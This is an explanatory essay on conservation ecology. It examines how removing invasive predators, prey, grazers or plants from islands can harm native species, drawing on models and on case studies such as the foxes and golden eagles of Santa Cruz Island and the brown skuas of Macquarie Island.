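In 2013 Allen and colleagues reported experiments in which poisoning dingoes had not released the smaller predators. Johnson, Crowther and colleagues (2014) disputed this conclusion in *Experiments in no-impact control of dingoes*. Their central objection, as the title suggests, was that the baiting may have done little to reduce dingoes. If so, the lack of any response from foxes and cats is weak evidence about how dingoes affect them. Poison can also kill foxes, so bait deaths could offset any increase caused by the loss of dingoes. Settling the question would require areas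 large enough to keep dingoes scarce for years and a method that does not harm foxes or cats.

Molsher, Newsome and colleagues (2017), in *Mesopredator Management*, tested how cats respond when foxes, the next predators down, are removed from an area with few dingoes. They found little sign that cats became more numerous. But the cats changed their diet and hunted more in open country, which could increase the danger to some prey in a way that predator counts alone would miss.

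### A model of cats, rats and birds

On islands, managers usually have to decide which predator to remove first. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 cats each eat 30 birds a year and also eat enough rats to keep the rat population at 2,000. If each rat takes one chick a year, the birds lose 3,000 to cats and 2,000 to rats, or 5,000 in all. Removing the cats helps the birds only if the rat population then stays below 5,000. If it grows to 8,000, the birds lose more each year than they did before.

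This calculation doesn't show how many rats there will be, which depends on their food and on how fast they breed. Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara (1999), in *Cats protecting birds*, built a model to work this out. It follows the numbers of birds (B), rats (R) and cats (C), with one equation for how fast each changes:

dB/dt = r_b B (1 − B/K_b) − η_b R × B/(S + B) − μ_b C × B/(B + R)

dR/dt = r_r R (1 − R/K_r) − μ_r C × R/(B + R)

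dC/dt = r_c C (1 − C/K_c)

The three r terms are the rates at which birds, rats and cats multiply when nothing limits them. K_b is the number of birds the island can support. S is the amount of other food for rats, such as seeds and insects. A rat eats birds at a rate η_b and other food at a rate η_s, while a cat eats birds at a rate μ_b and rats at a rate μ_r.

Each equation begins with growth that slows as the population nears its limit. In the first, the birds then lose some of their number to rats and some to cats. The fraction B/(S + B) is the share of the rats' available food that consists of birds, and B/(B + R) is the same share for cats. The limits for the two predators depend on how much food there is:

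K_r = B/η_b + S/η_s

K_c = B/μ_b + R/μ_r

In the model, a single predator species can eliminate the birds. When cats and rats are both present, all three species may persist, or the two predators may eliminate the birds and survive on the remaining food. Cats may also protect the birds by eliminating only the rats. Removing the cats removes the last term of the second equation, and the rat population grows towards the limit set by its food. Courchamp and colleagues concluded that managers should study the situation carefully before eradicating the cats.

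Some algebra on the equations shows when cats protect birds that are already scarce. Without cats, the rats level off at S/η_s and kill birds at a yearly rate of η_b/η_s per bird. The amount of other food cancels out, because more seeds support more rats but also make birds a smaller share of what each rat eats. With cats, the rats level off lower, by a fraction 1/r_r, and the rate at which they kill birds falls by the same fraction. But the cats also kill birds, at a rate of μ_b/μ_r per bird. Cats therefore protect scarce birds only if η_b/(η_s r_r) is larger than μ_b/μ_r.

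Rats breed so fast that they are hard to control. Russell and colleagues use a growth rate of 4 a year for rats, and at that rate cats would reduce their numbers by only a quarter. They also estimate that a rat could eat about 8 fledglings a year, or 300 portions of other food (an assumed figure), and that a cat could eat about 70 adult petrels or 244 rats. With these numbers, the benefit of cats to the birds is about 0.007 and the harm is about 0.29, roughly 40 times as much. Cats would be a net benefit only if rats very strongly preferred birds to their other food, or if cats ate very few birds.

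Fan and colleagues found flaws in the 1999 equations, which assume that once the birds are gone, each cat eats the same number of rats however few remain. The equations also ignore the time that predators of the same species spend on encounters with one another. Fan's team rebuilt the model around how a predator divides its time between searching, handling prey and dealing with rivals. They distinguished severe release, in which the rats eliminate the birds once the cats have gone, from mild release, in which the birds survive in smaller numbers.

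They proved that severe release follows the eradication of cats if

d_r < b_2 (1 − r σ/a_1)

Here d_r is the rate at which rats die of causes other than cats, b_2 is how fast they multiply on food other than birds, and r is how fast the birds multiply. a_1 measures how efficiently rats catch birds, and σ measures how much rats get in each other's way. The birds are most at risk when they breed slowly and the rats live well without them but are good at catching them. In one of the team's examples, the right-hand side is 0.375 and the rats' death rate is 0.15, so the birds die out after the cats go. In another, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the death rate is 0.3, and the birds survive in smaller numbers.

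Managers could also use this condition to protect the birds, because trapping or poisoning rats raises their death rate. In the first example, they could remove the cats without losing the birds if rat control added more than 0.225 to that rate. The order of removal can matter too. In some of the simulations, removing cats alone did not save birds that were already dying out, but removing the rats and then the cats restored them to the largest population the island could support.

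### Adults, chicks and long-lived seabirds

Both models treat all birds the same, as did the example with 5,000 lost birds. But a cat can kill an adult petrel, while a rat can usually kill only its egg or chick. Many seabirds breed slowly and live for decades, so losing an adult harms the population far more than losing a chick.

Russell and colleagues give figures for petrels that can be used to estimate the difference. About 66 per cent of fledglings survive the first stage of life, and 80 per cent of the remaining birds survive each of the next five years, which they spend at sea. Only about 22 per cent of fledglings therefore become adults, so it takes about 4.6 of them to replace one adult. The table applies this ratio to the invented island, assuming that all the birds the cats eat are adults.

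| Situation | Adults killed by cats | Chicks killed by rats | Total, each bird counted equally | Total, in chicks needed to replace the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cats and 2,000 rats | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | About 15,800 |
| No cats, 4,000 rats | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| No cats, 8,000 rats | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| No cats, 20,000 rats | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If every bird counts equally, removing the cats backfires if the rat population rises above 5,000. If adults are counted at their replacement value, the break-even point rises to about 15,800 rats. If cats killed both adults and chicks, the break-even point would lie between the two. For Christmas Island's red-tailed tropicbirds, *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* equates one cat with 30 to 174 rats.

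Cats can kill adult seabirds quickly. *Cat Gets Its Tern* (Greenwell, Calver and Loneragan, 2019) cites a study of Natividad Island, Mexico, where 25 cats were largely responsible for the deaths of about 1,000 black-vented shearwaters in a month.

Russell and colleagues built the difference between adults and chicks into a model with separate equations for fledglings, each year at sea and breeding adults. They introduced one pregnant rat, one pregnant cat or both to a simulated island with a stable petrel population. With rats alone, the petrels declined and then levelled off. With cats, or with both predators, the petrels went extinct within 50 years.

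The team then simulated cat control starting 40 years after the cats arrived. Killing 80 per cent of the cats each year, which effectively eradicated them in about five years, saved the petrels, but killing 20 per cent did not. Rats boomed afterwards only where they had ten times as much other food, and even there the boom made little difference to the petrels' recovery. Russell and colleagues recommended eradicating cats promptly where long-lived seabirds are in decline, rather than delaying for fear of a rat boom.

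The model leaves out sudden rat booms caused by a glut of food, and its result may not hold for short-lived land birds, or for storm petrels small enough for rats to kill as adults. Rats can also do serious damage by killing only chicks. Using the petrel figures above, each adult produces about 0.097 new adults a year, and the yearly death rate is 0.07. The population would shrink if predators took more than about 28 per cent of the chicks, even if they killed no adults.

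Some colonies lose far more than that. Ringler, Russell and Le Corre (2015), in *Trophic roles of black rats and seabird impacts on tropical islands*, studied Europa, an island in the Mozambique Channel that has rats and barn owls but no cats. On its main island, an average of 4.8 per cent of red-tailed tropicbird nests produced a fledged chick. On a nearby islet, where the researchers controlled the rats in 2008, the rate was 32 per cent that year, compared with 8.2 per cent on the main island. When the control lapsed the next year, the islet's rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Removing cats may be more urgent where both predators live, but the remaining rats can still harm seabirds.

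### Little Barrier Island

The best-known field evidence for mesopredator release on an island comes from Little Barrier Island, a nature reserve in New Zealand. Cook's petrels nest there and once shared the island with cats and Pacific rats. Managers eradicated the cats first and the rats much later. A 25-year study of the petrels' breeding, which both Russell's and Ringler's teams discuss, covers periods with both predators, with rats alone and with neither.

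Ringler and colleagues report that breeding success fell considerably after the cats were gone and improved only after the rats were gone too. Courchamp's model would predict this sequence if cats had been keeping rat numbers down. This is also better evidence than a comparison of different islands, because the same colony went through all three conditions.

But the argument has two gaps. Ringler and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the rats became more numerous after the cats disappeared. The rats might have changed their behaviour instead, as cats did in Australia after foxes were removed, but nobody has shown that either. The study also measured breeding, not adult survival. Russell and colleagues point out that without data on adult deaths, nobody can tell whether the petrel population as a whole did better or worse. Adult survival probably rose once there were no cats to kill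 breeding birds, and that rise could have outweighed the loss of chicks.

The result also fits both kinds of model. Russell's model predicts poor breeding when only rats are present, even though removing cats benefits the birds in that model. Counts of breeding adults over the same years would have been a better test.

The rats also did more harm to petrels nesting high on the island than to those lower down, possibly because there was less other food at high altitude. This complicates the idea of release, as Russell and colleagues explain. Where food is scarce, the rats cannot increase much when the cats go, because the food supply already limits their numbers, but each rat may rely more heavily on chicks. The worst damage to nests can therefore occur where the number of rats changes least. A manager who looked only at the average for the whole island would miss this, and one who checked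 only the low-lying burrows would underestimate the problem.

Evidence from other islands is more favourable to removing cats. Russell and colleagues cite a forested tropical island where adult seabirds survived better after managers eradicated the cats, although the rats remained. Seabirds also benefited overall on Ascension Island and Wake Atoll, but managers were also controlling rats there during the cat eradications, so these two cases do not show what removing cats alone would have done. Fan and colleagues mention a less successful attempt on Amsterdam Island in the Indian Ocean, where managers reportedly abandoned cat control because rats and mice had increased.

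### Where cats were not holding rodents down

Removing a top predator releases a smaller one only if the larger predator was limiting it. Fan and colleagues cite work suggesting that release is most likely when predators keep prey well below the numbers the prey's food would support, when few of the animals are omnivores, and when there are few kinds of top predator or all of them disappear together. Rats eat a wide range of food and breed quickly, so many islands do not meet these conditions.

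Terceira, in the Azores, appears to be one of them. For *Nest predation of Cory's shearwater Calonectris borealis (Aves, Procellariiformes) by introduced mammals*, Lamelas-Lopez, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) monitored 35 shearwater nests with automatic cameras through one breeding season. Predators destroyed nine nests. The team used the camera images to identify black rats as the predators at two and a cat at one, and attributed the other six losses to rats because rats had been very active around those nests.

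Nests with more rat activity were less likely to survive, but rat activity was not related to how often cats visited. It was lower where plants covered the nest entrance and tended to be higher further from town. The team takes this as support for earlier findings that food, not predation, mainly controls predator numbers in the Azores.

An earlier study on Corvo, another island in the Azores, found the opposite, with nests doing better where rats were more active. Cats were the main nest predator there, and the rats apparently gave them something else to eat. Cats are Corvo's only top predator, while Terceira also has ferrets, weasels and dogs. The same two species can therefore affect birds differently on different islands in the Azores. Cats were present throughout the Terceira study, so differences between its 35 nests in one year cannot show what the rats would do if the island had no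 cats.

The record after removal is much longer on Marion Island, a South African island in the sub-Antarctic. People brought cats there in 1948 to control mice at the research station. *Brown skuas coastward shift puzzles scientists* (Mbulaheni, 2026), a University of Cape Town article, reports that the cats became a wild population of about 2,000 and killed an estimated 450,000 burrowing petrels a year. Hunters killed the last cat in 1991. The mice remained and now eat petrel eggs and chicks.

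McClelland, Altwegg and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change leads to increasing population density*, traced a rise in mouse numbers to drier weather, which gave the mice a longer season in which to breed. The number of mice at the yearly peak rose by 430 per cent between 1979–80 and 2008–11. The cats were eradicated in the middle of that period, so a before-and-after comparison would seem to show mesopredator release. The team attributed the rise to an earlier breeding season, which was closely related to the number of days without rain or snow in the months when mice do not breed.

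This does not rule out some contribution from the loss of the cats, but it shows how easily the timing of a removal can mislead. The loss of the virus caused the same difficulty on Macquarie. Whatever caused their increase, the mice have done a lot of damage. McClelland and colleagues report that the mice reduced the total weight of invertebrates in some habitats by up to a factor of 100.

Mice have slowed the petrels' recovery, which has been only modest since 1991. Removing a predator that killed hundreds of thousands of birds a year was a large gain, even though another predator remained. South Africa is now preparing to eradicate the mice.

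Brown skuas, a native predator on Marion, have also not responded as ecologists expected. These large seabirds eat petrels, penguins and carrion. With cats no longer competing for petrels, more skuas should have nested inland, where petrels had been an important part of their diet. Mbulaheni describes a survey led by Michelle Risi that found 983 skua breeding territories in 2023, compared with 878 in 1987–88. Coastal territories had increased by 39 per cent, while inland ones had fallen by 31 per cent. More than 90 per cent of territories are now in the coastal lowlands, mostly around penguin colonies, although several penguin populations have declined.

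Skuas live near the top of the food web and should have been among the first to benefit from more petrels, yet after 32 years the inland population is smaller than it was when there were cats. Risi's team suggests several possible reasons, including the skuas' loyalty to established breeding sites, how easy different prey are to reach, and the uneven recovery of petrel species, but cannot yet separate their effects.

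### Wekas after the rats

Mesopredator release usually increases the numbers of an unwanted animal, but the predator that benefits can also be native to the region. One example is the weka, a New Zealand native that people introduced to several of the Rakiura Tītī Islands, in the far south of the country, about a century ago. Māori families harvest the chicks of the tītī, or sooty shearwater, there each year.

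Ship rats also lived on some of the islands, where they ate weka eggs or chicks and competed with wekas for fruit and insects. In 2006, managers eradicated the rats from Taukihepa, the largest of the islands, and the wekas then increased significantly. Carpenter, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this increase had harmed the shearwaters in *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density*. They followed 126 nests, at three sites with wekas and two without, from egg-laying until shortly before the chicks were due to leave.

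Breeding success ranged from 0.39 to 0.88 between sites, but the team found no clear overall effect of wekas. Two of the three sites with wekas had success above 0.8. The third, Parekiore on Taukihepa, had the lowest success of all and the most wekas on camera. People hunt wekas at the two successful sites but not at Parekiore. This pattern would fit wekas doing harm only when there are many of them, but one poor site is not enough to establish that.

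Average breeding success at the two sites on Taukihepa was 0.62, compared with 0.81 at three sites in a 2003 study, before the rat eradication. Such a drop would be expected if removing the rats had released the wekas. But Carpenter and colleagues put little weight on the comparison because each figure comes from a single year, and conditions at sea make shearwater breeding vary widely from year to year.

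The cameras recorded wekas taking two eggs and killing chicks at four of the monitored burrows. The cameras probably missed other cases, because the batteries in 21 of the 58 at the weka sites failed well before the late-January check, and chicks are most vulnerable soon after hatching. Taking the two eggs may have done no harm, since they were dirty and might already have been abandoned.

The size of the shearwater colonies probably limits the damage. An estimated 14.6 million tītī nest on the islands, and wekas can kill their chicks only during the eight weeks or so each year when the chicks are small enough. Wekas eat other food for the rest of the year, so their numbers do not depend closely on the number of chicks. If the shearwaters declined because of warmer seas, fishing or harvesting, the same number of wekas would take a larger share of the remaining chicks.

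*The Wildcat That Lives in Me*, a review mainly about free-roaming cats in Brazil, describes a similar case on another island, where native milk snakes ate large numbers of bird eggs after cats and rats were removed.

Managers can't treat a native predator as they would a second invader. The subspecies of weka on the Tītī Islands is rare elsewhere, and New Zealand officially ranks it as more threatened than the shearwaters it eats. Rakiura Māori, who decide what happens on the islands, are divided over whether to remove it. Carpenter and colleagues suggest organised hunting instead, to keep weka numbers down without eliminating them.

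## Removing prey that native predators had come to eat

Wekas increased after managers removed the rats from Taukihepa, but other native predators lose food when an invader they had been eating is removed. They may hunt native animals harder, or they may raise fewer young and become scarcer. The change in hunting usually happens faster. An eagle can switch prey within days, but eagles live for many years, so their numbers fall slowly after they lose a food supply.

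The yearly toll on a native species is the number of predators multiplied by how many animals of that species each one kills. After the introduced prey is removed, each predator kills more of the native species almost at once, but the number of predators falls only gradually, so the toll can rise sharply before it falls. A rare species may not survive a few such years, though a common one usually can.

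### Pigs, eagles and foxes on Santa Cruz Island

Santa Cruz Island covers 249 square kilometres and lies about 30 kilometres off southern California. Its dominant predator was the island fox, a cat-sized relative of the mainland grey fox that had evolved without large birds of prey that hunted on land. People brought pigs in the 1850s. Golden eagles, native to the mainland, visited only occasionally until the early 1980s. Collins and Latta (2009), in *Food Habits of Nesting Golden Eagles*, used the layers in old nests to date the eagles' first breeding there to the late 1980s or early 1990s.

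Pigs had therefore lived there for well over a century before golden eagles settled. In UC Santa Cruz's *On California's Channel Islands, native predators became prey* (2001), Latta suggests a reason for the delay. Bald eagles, which defend their territories fiercely and eat mostly fish and seabirds, may have kept golden eagles out until hunting and DDT pollution wiped out the islands' bald eagles by 1960. The pigs then gave golden eagles enough food to stay and breed.

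The fox population on Santa Cruz fell from 1,500 to fewer than 100 in less than a decade, according to The Nature Conservancy, which owns most of the island. Eagles also hunted on the neighbouring islands, and by the end of 2001 there was one wild fox left on San Miguel and none on Santa Rosa. The biologist Gary Roemer had gone to Santa Cruz to study the foxes' social behaviour and found his radio-collared animals dying. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Path of the Island Fox* (2026) reports that biologists on San Miguel found a fox dead in 1997, two weeks after they had collared it, with a golden eagle feather beside the body.

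In an interview with Sridhar (2017, *Revisiting Roemer et al. 2002*), Roemer attributed the fox declines on the three northern islands to eagles. Disease was the obvious alternative explanation, since distemper killed about three-quarters of the foxes on Santa Catalina, further south.

Pigs and foxes hardly compete, but the arrival of eagles that fed on pigs was disastrous for foxes. Ecologists call this apparent competition, in which two prey species share a predator and the abundance of one harms the other. Franck Courchamp uses the term hyperpredation for the same process when it involves introduced prey. His earlier work on rabbits, cats and seabirds, the combination found on Macquarie Island, alerted Roemer that pigs might be harming foxes in this way.

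A simplified equation, much cruder than the published models, shows why the foxes could not recover:

dF/dt = (r − aE) F

Foxes decline whenever the number of eagles, E, is larger than r/a, where r is the rate at which foxes multiply when no eagles hunt them and a is the rate at which one eagle kills foxes, as a fraction of the fox population per year. If eagles had only foxes to eat, E would drop as foxes became scarce, and the foxes could recover. But the eagles also ate pigs, which kept E high however few foxes remained. Roemer and his colleagues estimated that as few as seven eagles could have caused the original decline.

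Foxes were also unusually easy for eagles to overhunt. As Josh Donlan, another of the biologists, explained to UC Santa Cruz, pigs have large litters throughout the year, and piglets soon grow too big for an eagle to kill. Skunks are active at night, when eagles do not hunt. Foxes have one small litter each spring, are often out by day, and never grow too big for an eagle to kill.

### Which animal to remove first

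In 2002, Roemer, Donlan and Courchamp published a model of the pigs, eagles, foxes and skunks that included competition between foxes and skunks. Much of its input came from field data, and the team estimated what the eagles ate from stable isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight, and whose proportions in an animal's tissue reflect its food). The model accounted for the whole pattern, in which pigs let eagles colonise, eagles reduced the foxes, and skunks multiplied because they had fewer foxes to compete with.

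In *Science* in 2003, Courchamp, Woodroffe and Roemer used a model of pigs, eagles and foxes to examine whether removing the pigs would save the foxes. In their model, if managers removed the pigs first, the eagles could concentrate on the remaining foxes and drive them to extinction sooner. In the equation above, E would stay the same for a while and a would rise. Hungry eagles would eventually leave or fail to breed, but a population of about a hundred foxes might not last that long.

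The safer order was to remove the eagles first, but they are hard to catch, and federal law protects them although they are not endangered. The 2003 paper therefore raised the question of killing members of one protected species to save another, as UC Davis' *Fox or Eagle* explains. Donlan defended the idea to High Country News by noting that wind turbines at Altamont Pass, east of San Francisco, killed 40 to 60 golden eagles a year. Jon Jarvis, a regional director of the National Park Service, was less certain. The agency had already faced lawsuits for trying to remove rats and pigs, and it never adopted the proposal to kill the eagles.

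Instead, trappers caught 44 golden eagles alive between 1999 and 2006 and moved them to the mainland, eventually using net guns fired from helicopters. The Park Service and The Nature Conservancy also bred foxes in captivity, and biologists released 61 young bald eagles on Santa Cruz, hoping they would keep golden eagles away. Hunters killed the pigs near the end of this effort, in 2005 and 2006, removing 5,036 in about 15 months.

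Results from before the pig hunt support the decision to remove the eagles first. Coonan (2005) reports that by the end of the 2003 breeding season about 80 per cent of the wild foxes on Santa Cruz were surviving each year, the level a stable population needs. Removing eagles had apparently helped even though thousands of pigs were still there. But the remaining eagles killed seven of the 12 captive foxes released there in 2002 and 2003 within five weeks of their release.

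### The pair that escaped capture

One pair of eagles in Laguna Canyon evaded the trappers and nested in 2006, after the pigs had gone. Their nest provided an accidental test of the model's warning. In *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, Paul Collins, Brian Latta and Roemer compared the bones in that nest with those in a nest the pair had used earlier. They multiplied the smallest number of animals that could account for the bones by typical body weights. Foxes rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent of the prey by weight, and native birds from 3.4 to 48.5 per cent.

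The rise in foxes' share of this pair's prey to 51.5 per cent does not by itself prove that the pair killed more foxes, because the share would also rise if pigs simply dropped out of the total. Piglets had made up between 67 and 79 per cent of the prey. Without them, and with nothing else changed, foxes already account for more than half of what is left.

The numbers of foxes found in the nests are better evidence. Collins and Latta counted a total of at least nine foxes across the six nests that eagles had used before the pigs were removed, and 12 to 14 in the 2006 nest. Eagles also throw uneaten remains out of their nests, so they probably killed more foxes than these counts show. Biologists attributed more than 20 fox deaths to the pair between July 2005 and June 2006. The nest counts are not fully comparable, because radio collars and implanted tags helped to identify foxes at the later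 nest, but the difference is large.

Collins, Latta and Roemer considered three other explanations:

- The pair may always have preferred foxes and simply found more of them once other eagles had gone. Fox numbers did rise, from about 137 in 2001 to 264 in 2006. The team replied that foxes were still about seven times scarcer than before the eagles came, and that this increase was small beside the loss of more than 5,000 pigs.
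- Removing neighbouring eagles may have opened up better fox-hunting areas. The team thought this unlikely, because both nests were in the same canyon and breeding eagles elsewhere hunt fairly close to the nest. But they did not know the size of the pair's territory after the pigs had gone, so they could not rule it out.
- Foxes may have become less wary as eagles grew rare. Wild foxes had in fact become less active by day, which should have made them harder to catch.

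The last reply is weaker for foxes raised in captivity, which had not made this change. The National Park Service's *Endangered Island Fox* records 99 foxes released on Santa Cruz between 2003 and 2008, so inexperienced foxes may have been much of the pair's prey. The first reply also doesn't rule out some effect of rising fox numbers, since the population had almost doubled. The loss of the pigs is still the most likely main cause, because these eagles had relied on piglets more heavily than most and had to replace them.

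Golden eagles have also switched prey elsewhere. In Idaho they turned to other prey when jackrabbits became scarce. In Spain, two viral diseases destroyed much of the rabbit population, and eagles shifted to other mammals, birds and reptiles. *Predation impact on threatened spur-thighed tortoises by golden eagles* examines whether this shift now threatens the tortoise species. Conservation work had meanwhile increased the number of eagles there, so the tortoises faced more eagles with fewer rabbits to eat.

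The evidence from Santa Cruz after the pigs were removed comes from one breeding attempt by one pair at one nest, and Collins, Latta and Roemer acknowledge the lack of replication. It supports the prediction that eagles would switch to foxes, but it doesn't establish whether removing the pigs first would have made foxes extinct. That depends on how many eagles would have stayed and what each would have killed.

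A rough calculation, which the team did not publish, suggests the danger was real. A pair that killed twenty foxes a year would take nearly 8 per cent of a population of 264. If 80 per cent of the foxes must survive each year to keep the population stable, three such pairs would kill too many even if no fox died of anything else. At least six pairs had nested on the island before the trapping. The Laguna birds ate more foxes than the others even when pigs were plentiful, so six typical pairs might have killed fewer than this suggests. But the fox population had been much smaller a few years earlier, when the same number of deaths would have been a larger share of it.

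The Park Service estimated that by 2009 there were about 1,000 foxes on Santa Cruz, 390 on Santa Rosa and 320 on San Miguel. In 2016 the US government took all three northern subspecies off the endangered list. Their recovery was the fastest of any mammal under the Endangered Species Act. Island Conservation, a charity that works on eradications, describes the foxes as thriving, though biologists still monitor them.

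Deer and elk stayed on Santa Rosa after the pigs had gone from Santa Cruz, and Collins and Latta warned that fawns and calves could attract golden eagles again. Bald eagles may also threaten the foxes. Biologists found bald eagle feathers beside fox carcasses on Santa Rosa, and remains in old bald eagle nests show that these birds ate foxes in the past.

### Brown skuas on Macquarie Island

The rabbits on Macquarie had also become an important part of the summer diet of a native predator, the brown skua. Skuas hunted them in pairs, sometimes by digging at a burrow and catching the young as they fled. Nobody had attempted a rabbit eradication on the scale of Macquarie's before. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, used ten years of breeding surveys to measure its effect on the skuas.

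Skua nest density fell by 48 per cent, from 7.14 nests per square kilometre before the eradication (95 per cent confidence interval 6.01–8.27) to 3.73 in the first three years afterwards (2.96–4.51). The average number of chicks per nest fell from 1.01 to as low as 0.38.

The two declines compound each other. Before the eradication, nest density times chicks per nest was about 7.2 chicks per square kilometre. In the next four years, the average density recovered to 4.46 nests per square kilometre, but most pairs still raised no chick, and the average stayed below one chick for every two nests. That is at most 2.2 chicks per square kilometre, less than a third of the earlier figure.

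More than 500 skuas also died after eating poisoned carcasses. Managers had planned the baiting for winter, when most skuas are away. After finding many dead birds, they released a second rabbit virus, which killed around 90 per cent of the rabbits without exposing scavengers to poison. Staff then collected any rabbit carcasses they found. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, a research programme funded by the Australian government, credits these measures with preventing a catastrophic decline.

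The loss of nests could therefore have come from missing food, dead adults or both. The researchers modelled how far nest numbers should have fallen from the loss of rabbits alone and attributed any further decline to poison. In three of the four survey areas, the missing rabbits explained the initial decline, but on part of the west coast, poisoning accounted for up to 95 per cent of it. Skuas also died in places where they did not normally hunt rabbits, perhaps after eating poisoned ducks or gulls.

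This method is only as reliable as the model's estimate for an island with no rabbits. *Macquarie Island Brown Skua breeding and diet data* (2025) pairs older nest counts with rabbit estimates from 1974–75 to 2009–10, but the island had thousands of rabbits throughout those years, so any prediction for zero rabbits based on that record is an extrapolation. The hub's summary also describes poisoning as a larger immediate impact than the loss of prey. That is hard to reconcile with the results for three of the four areas, unless it refers to the number of birds killed and not to nests.

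The researchers had independent evidence that food mattered. They compared carbon and nitrogen isotopes in skua chicks' feathers with those in possible prey, and found that penguins had become the main food of nearly all the skuas. Skuas nesting near penguin colonies recovered best. Travers (2021), in *The diet, breeding, and ecological role of brown skuas*, tracked breeding adults by GPS and found that those with little prey nearby searched longer for food and raised chicks less successfully. Poison cannot easily explain why breeding was still failing years after the baiting in the places furthest from penguins.

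It is harder to establish whether rabbits had inflated the skua population, which would make some of the decline a return to normal. Mary-Anne Lea, one of the researchers, argued in IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island* that rabbits had probably only maintained skua numbers, by replacing the petrels that cats and rats had destroyed. The surveys from just before the eradication came soon after the rabbit boom, so they may still overstate normal skua numbers. But nest numbers later fell to the lowest on record, below those of the 1980s and 1990s, when there were far fewer rabbits.

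Recovery has been uneven. According to NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How the brown-skua, a top-native predator, is responding to rabbit eradication* (2021), nest numbers reached 75 per cent of their earlier level five years after the eradication. On the northern central plateau they fell to 45 per cent and showed no significant recovery in seven years. Nest numbers recovered most on the north-west coast, reaching 78 per cent in the last survey year, but breeding success there had dropped by 87 per cent and was the lowest of the four areas. Adult skuas can keep returning to a site where they no longer raise many chicks, so nest counts alone would overstate the recovery there.

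The published counts end with the 2017–18 season. The skuas' food supply should have improved since then, because burrowing petrels are returning, though *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off* (Bird, Shaw and Fuller, 2024) describes that recovery as having only just begun. The skuas now also face H5N1 bird flu, which Australia first confirmed on the island in October 2026, in an elephant seal and a kelp gull (*Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*, The Straits Times, 2026). Because skuas scavenge, they are likely to come into contact with infected carcasses.

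### Why the skuas' native prey fared better than the foxes

Hungry skuas could have preyed on the returning petrels as the Laguna eagles preyed on foxes. Travers tested this with Antarctic prions, which are small burrowing petrels. He used burrow density to estimate how many prions were available, and feathers left at kill sites to estimate how many the skuas took. Where prions were scarce, skuas killed proportionally few of them.

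Ecologists describe this with a functional response, which is how the number of prey each predator kills depends on prey density (N). In the equations below, a measures how readily a predator catches prey and h is the time it spends on each kill.

Type II: kills = aN/(1 + ahN), so the risk to each prey animal is a/(1 + ahN)

Type III: kills = aN²/(1 + ahN²), so the risk to each prey animal is aN/(1 + ahN²)

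Under a Type II functional response, each prey animal's risk is highest when prey are rare, which can push a small population to extinction. Under Type III, the risk falls towards zero as prey become rare, perhaps because predators stop searching for them or because the survivors occupy the best hiding places. Travers found a Type III response for skuas hunting prions. Collins, Latta and Roemer thought that eagles hunting foxes fitted Type II, since the eagles kept taking foxes even when there was only about one fox per square kilometre.

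Travers estimated that skuas could hinder the recovery of only about 3.5 per cent of burrowing petrel species, those whose populations grow most slowly. The skuas could also turn to penguins, which are so numerous, with more than 1.5 million breeding royal penguins alone, that the researchers expect no effect on them. Santa Cruz had nothing comparable on land for eagles to hunt. This contrast helps explain the different outcomes, although the eagle result is inferred from one pair.

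### Hawks on Santiago

Travers also reviewed research on rabbit and rodent eradications and found that native predators were the only group with more reported harms than benefits. He notes that few studies had looked at long-term effects such as loss of prey. Researchers may also be more likely to publish when something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these reports how often predators suffer.

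Goats in the Galápagos were too large to be ordinary prey for the hawks there. Santiago Island had about 100,000 goats by 1970, and hunters killed the last of them in 2006. Rivera-Parra and colleagues (2012) marked hawks and looked for them again each year from 1998 to 2010. *Implications of goat eradication on the survivorship of the Galapagos hawk* reports that territorial adults survived less well after the goats had gone. Rivera's *Galapagos Hawk* reports that survival was lowest in 2005–06, the final year of the eradication campaign.

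Counts of young hawks without territories also fell, from 160 in 2005 to none in 2007. Some of this fall may have happened because the campaign had temporarily given the birds extra food. Former park rangers told Jaramillo, who later searched the island for hawk nests, that tens or even hundreds of hawks had followed the goat hunters, who cut open the carcasses for them.

Another possible cause is that plants grew back thickly once no goats were eating them. Galápagos hawks prefer to hunt over open ground with perches nearby, and goats had kept much of the island open. If so, the hawks lost hunting ground more than food. The study measured apparent survival, which counts a bird that leaves the area as dead. But territorial adults rarely move, so departures probably explain little of the adult decline. Rivera concluded that the eradication had affected the hawks, but that separating its effects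 from those of changes in prey would take further monitoring.

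## Removing grazers, and plants that native animals nest in

On Santiago, goats had kept the vegetation open enough for hawks to hunt. Elsewhere, goats, sheep and cattle had been suppressing introduced plants, which often spread faster than native ones once the animals were gone.

When the invasive species is a plant, removing it can deprive native animals of nesting cover. Whether the removed species is a grazer or a plant, the damage depends largely on what grows afterward and how soon.

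### A vine on Sarigan

Sarigan is an uninhabited volcanic island of about 500 hectares in the Mariana Islands, in the western Pacific. Goats and pigs were turning its forest into grassland, which threatened the Micronesian megapode, an endangered ground-dwelling bird. In *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002), Curt Kessler reports that hunters killed 904 goats and 68 pigs in January and February 1998. They shot 344 of the goats from a helicopter in the first week. Follow-up trips found only six more goats and no pigs.

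Biologists had marked out 13 permanent plots a year before the hunt and surveyed them again in each of the next three summers. The number of plant species in the plots rose from 7 in 1997 to 17, then 22, then 25. The number of tree species rose from four to nine, all of them native except papaya. Grassland plots that had been almost bare in 1997 were completely covered by 2000, and young trees were coming up where there had been grass.

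One of the new arrivals in the plots was *Operculina ventricosa*, an introduced vine that goats readily eat. Botanists had listed it on the island by 1979, but Kessler had not noticed it before the hunt. By 2000 it covered most of the native forest in the central valley and the short grassland around it. Kessler gives no measurement of how much of the island that was.

He also could not say whether the vine would hold back the forest. Tree saplings were still growing up through it. It kept the soil moist and shaded ground that the goats had stripped. Lizards and megapodes fed in it. The vine grew poorly under coconut palms and in the tall swordgrass.

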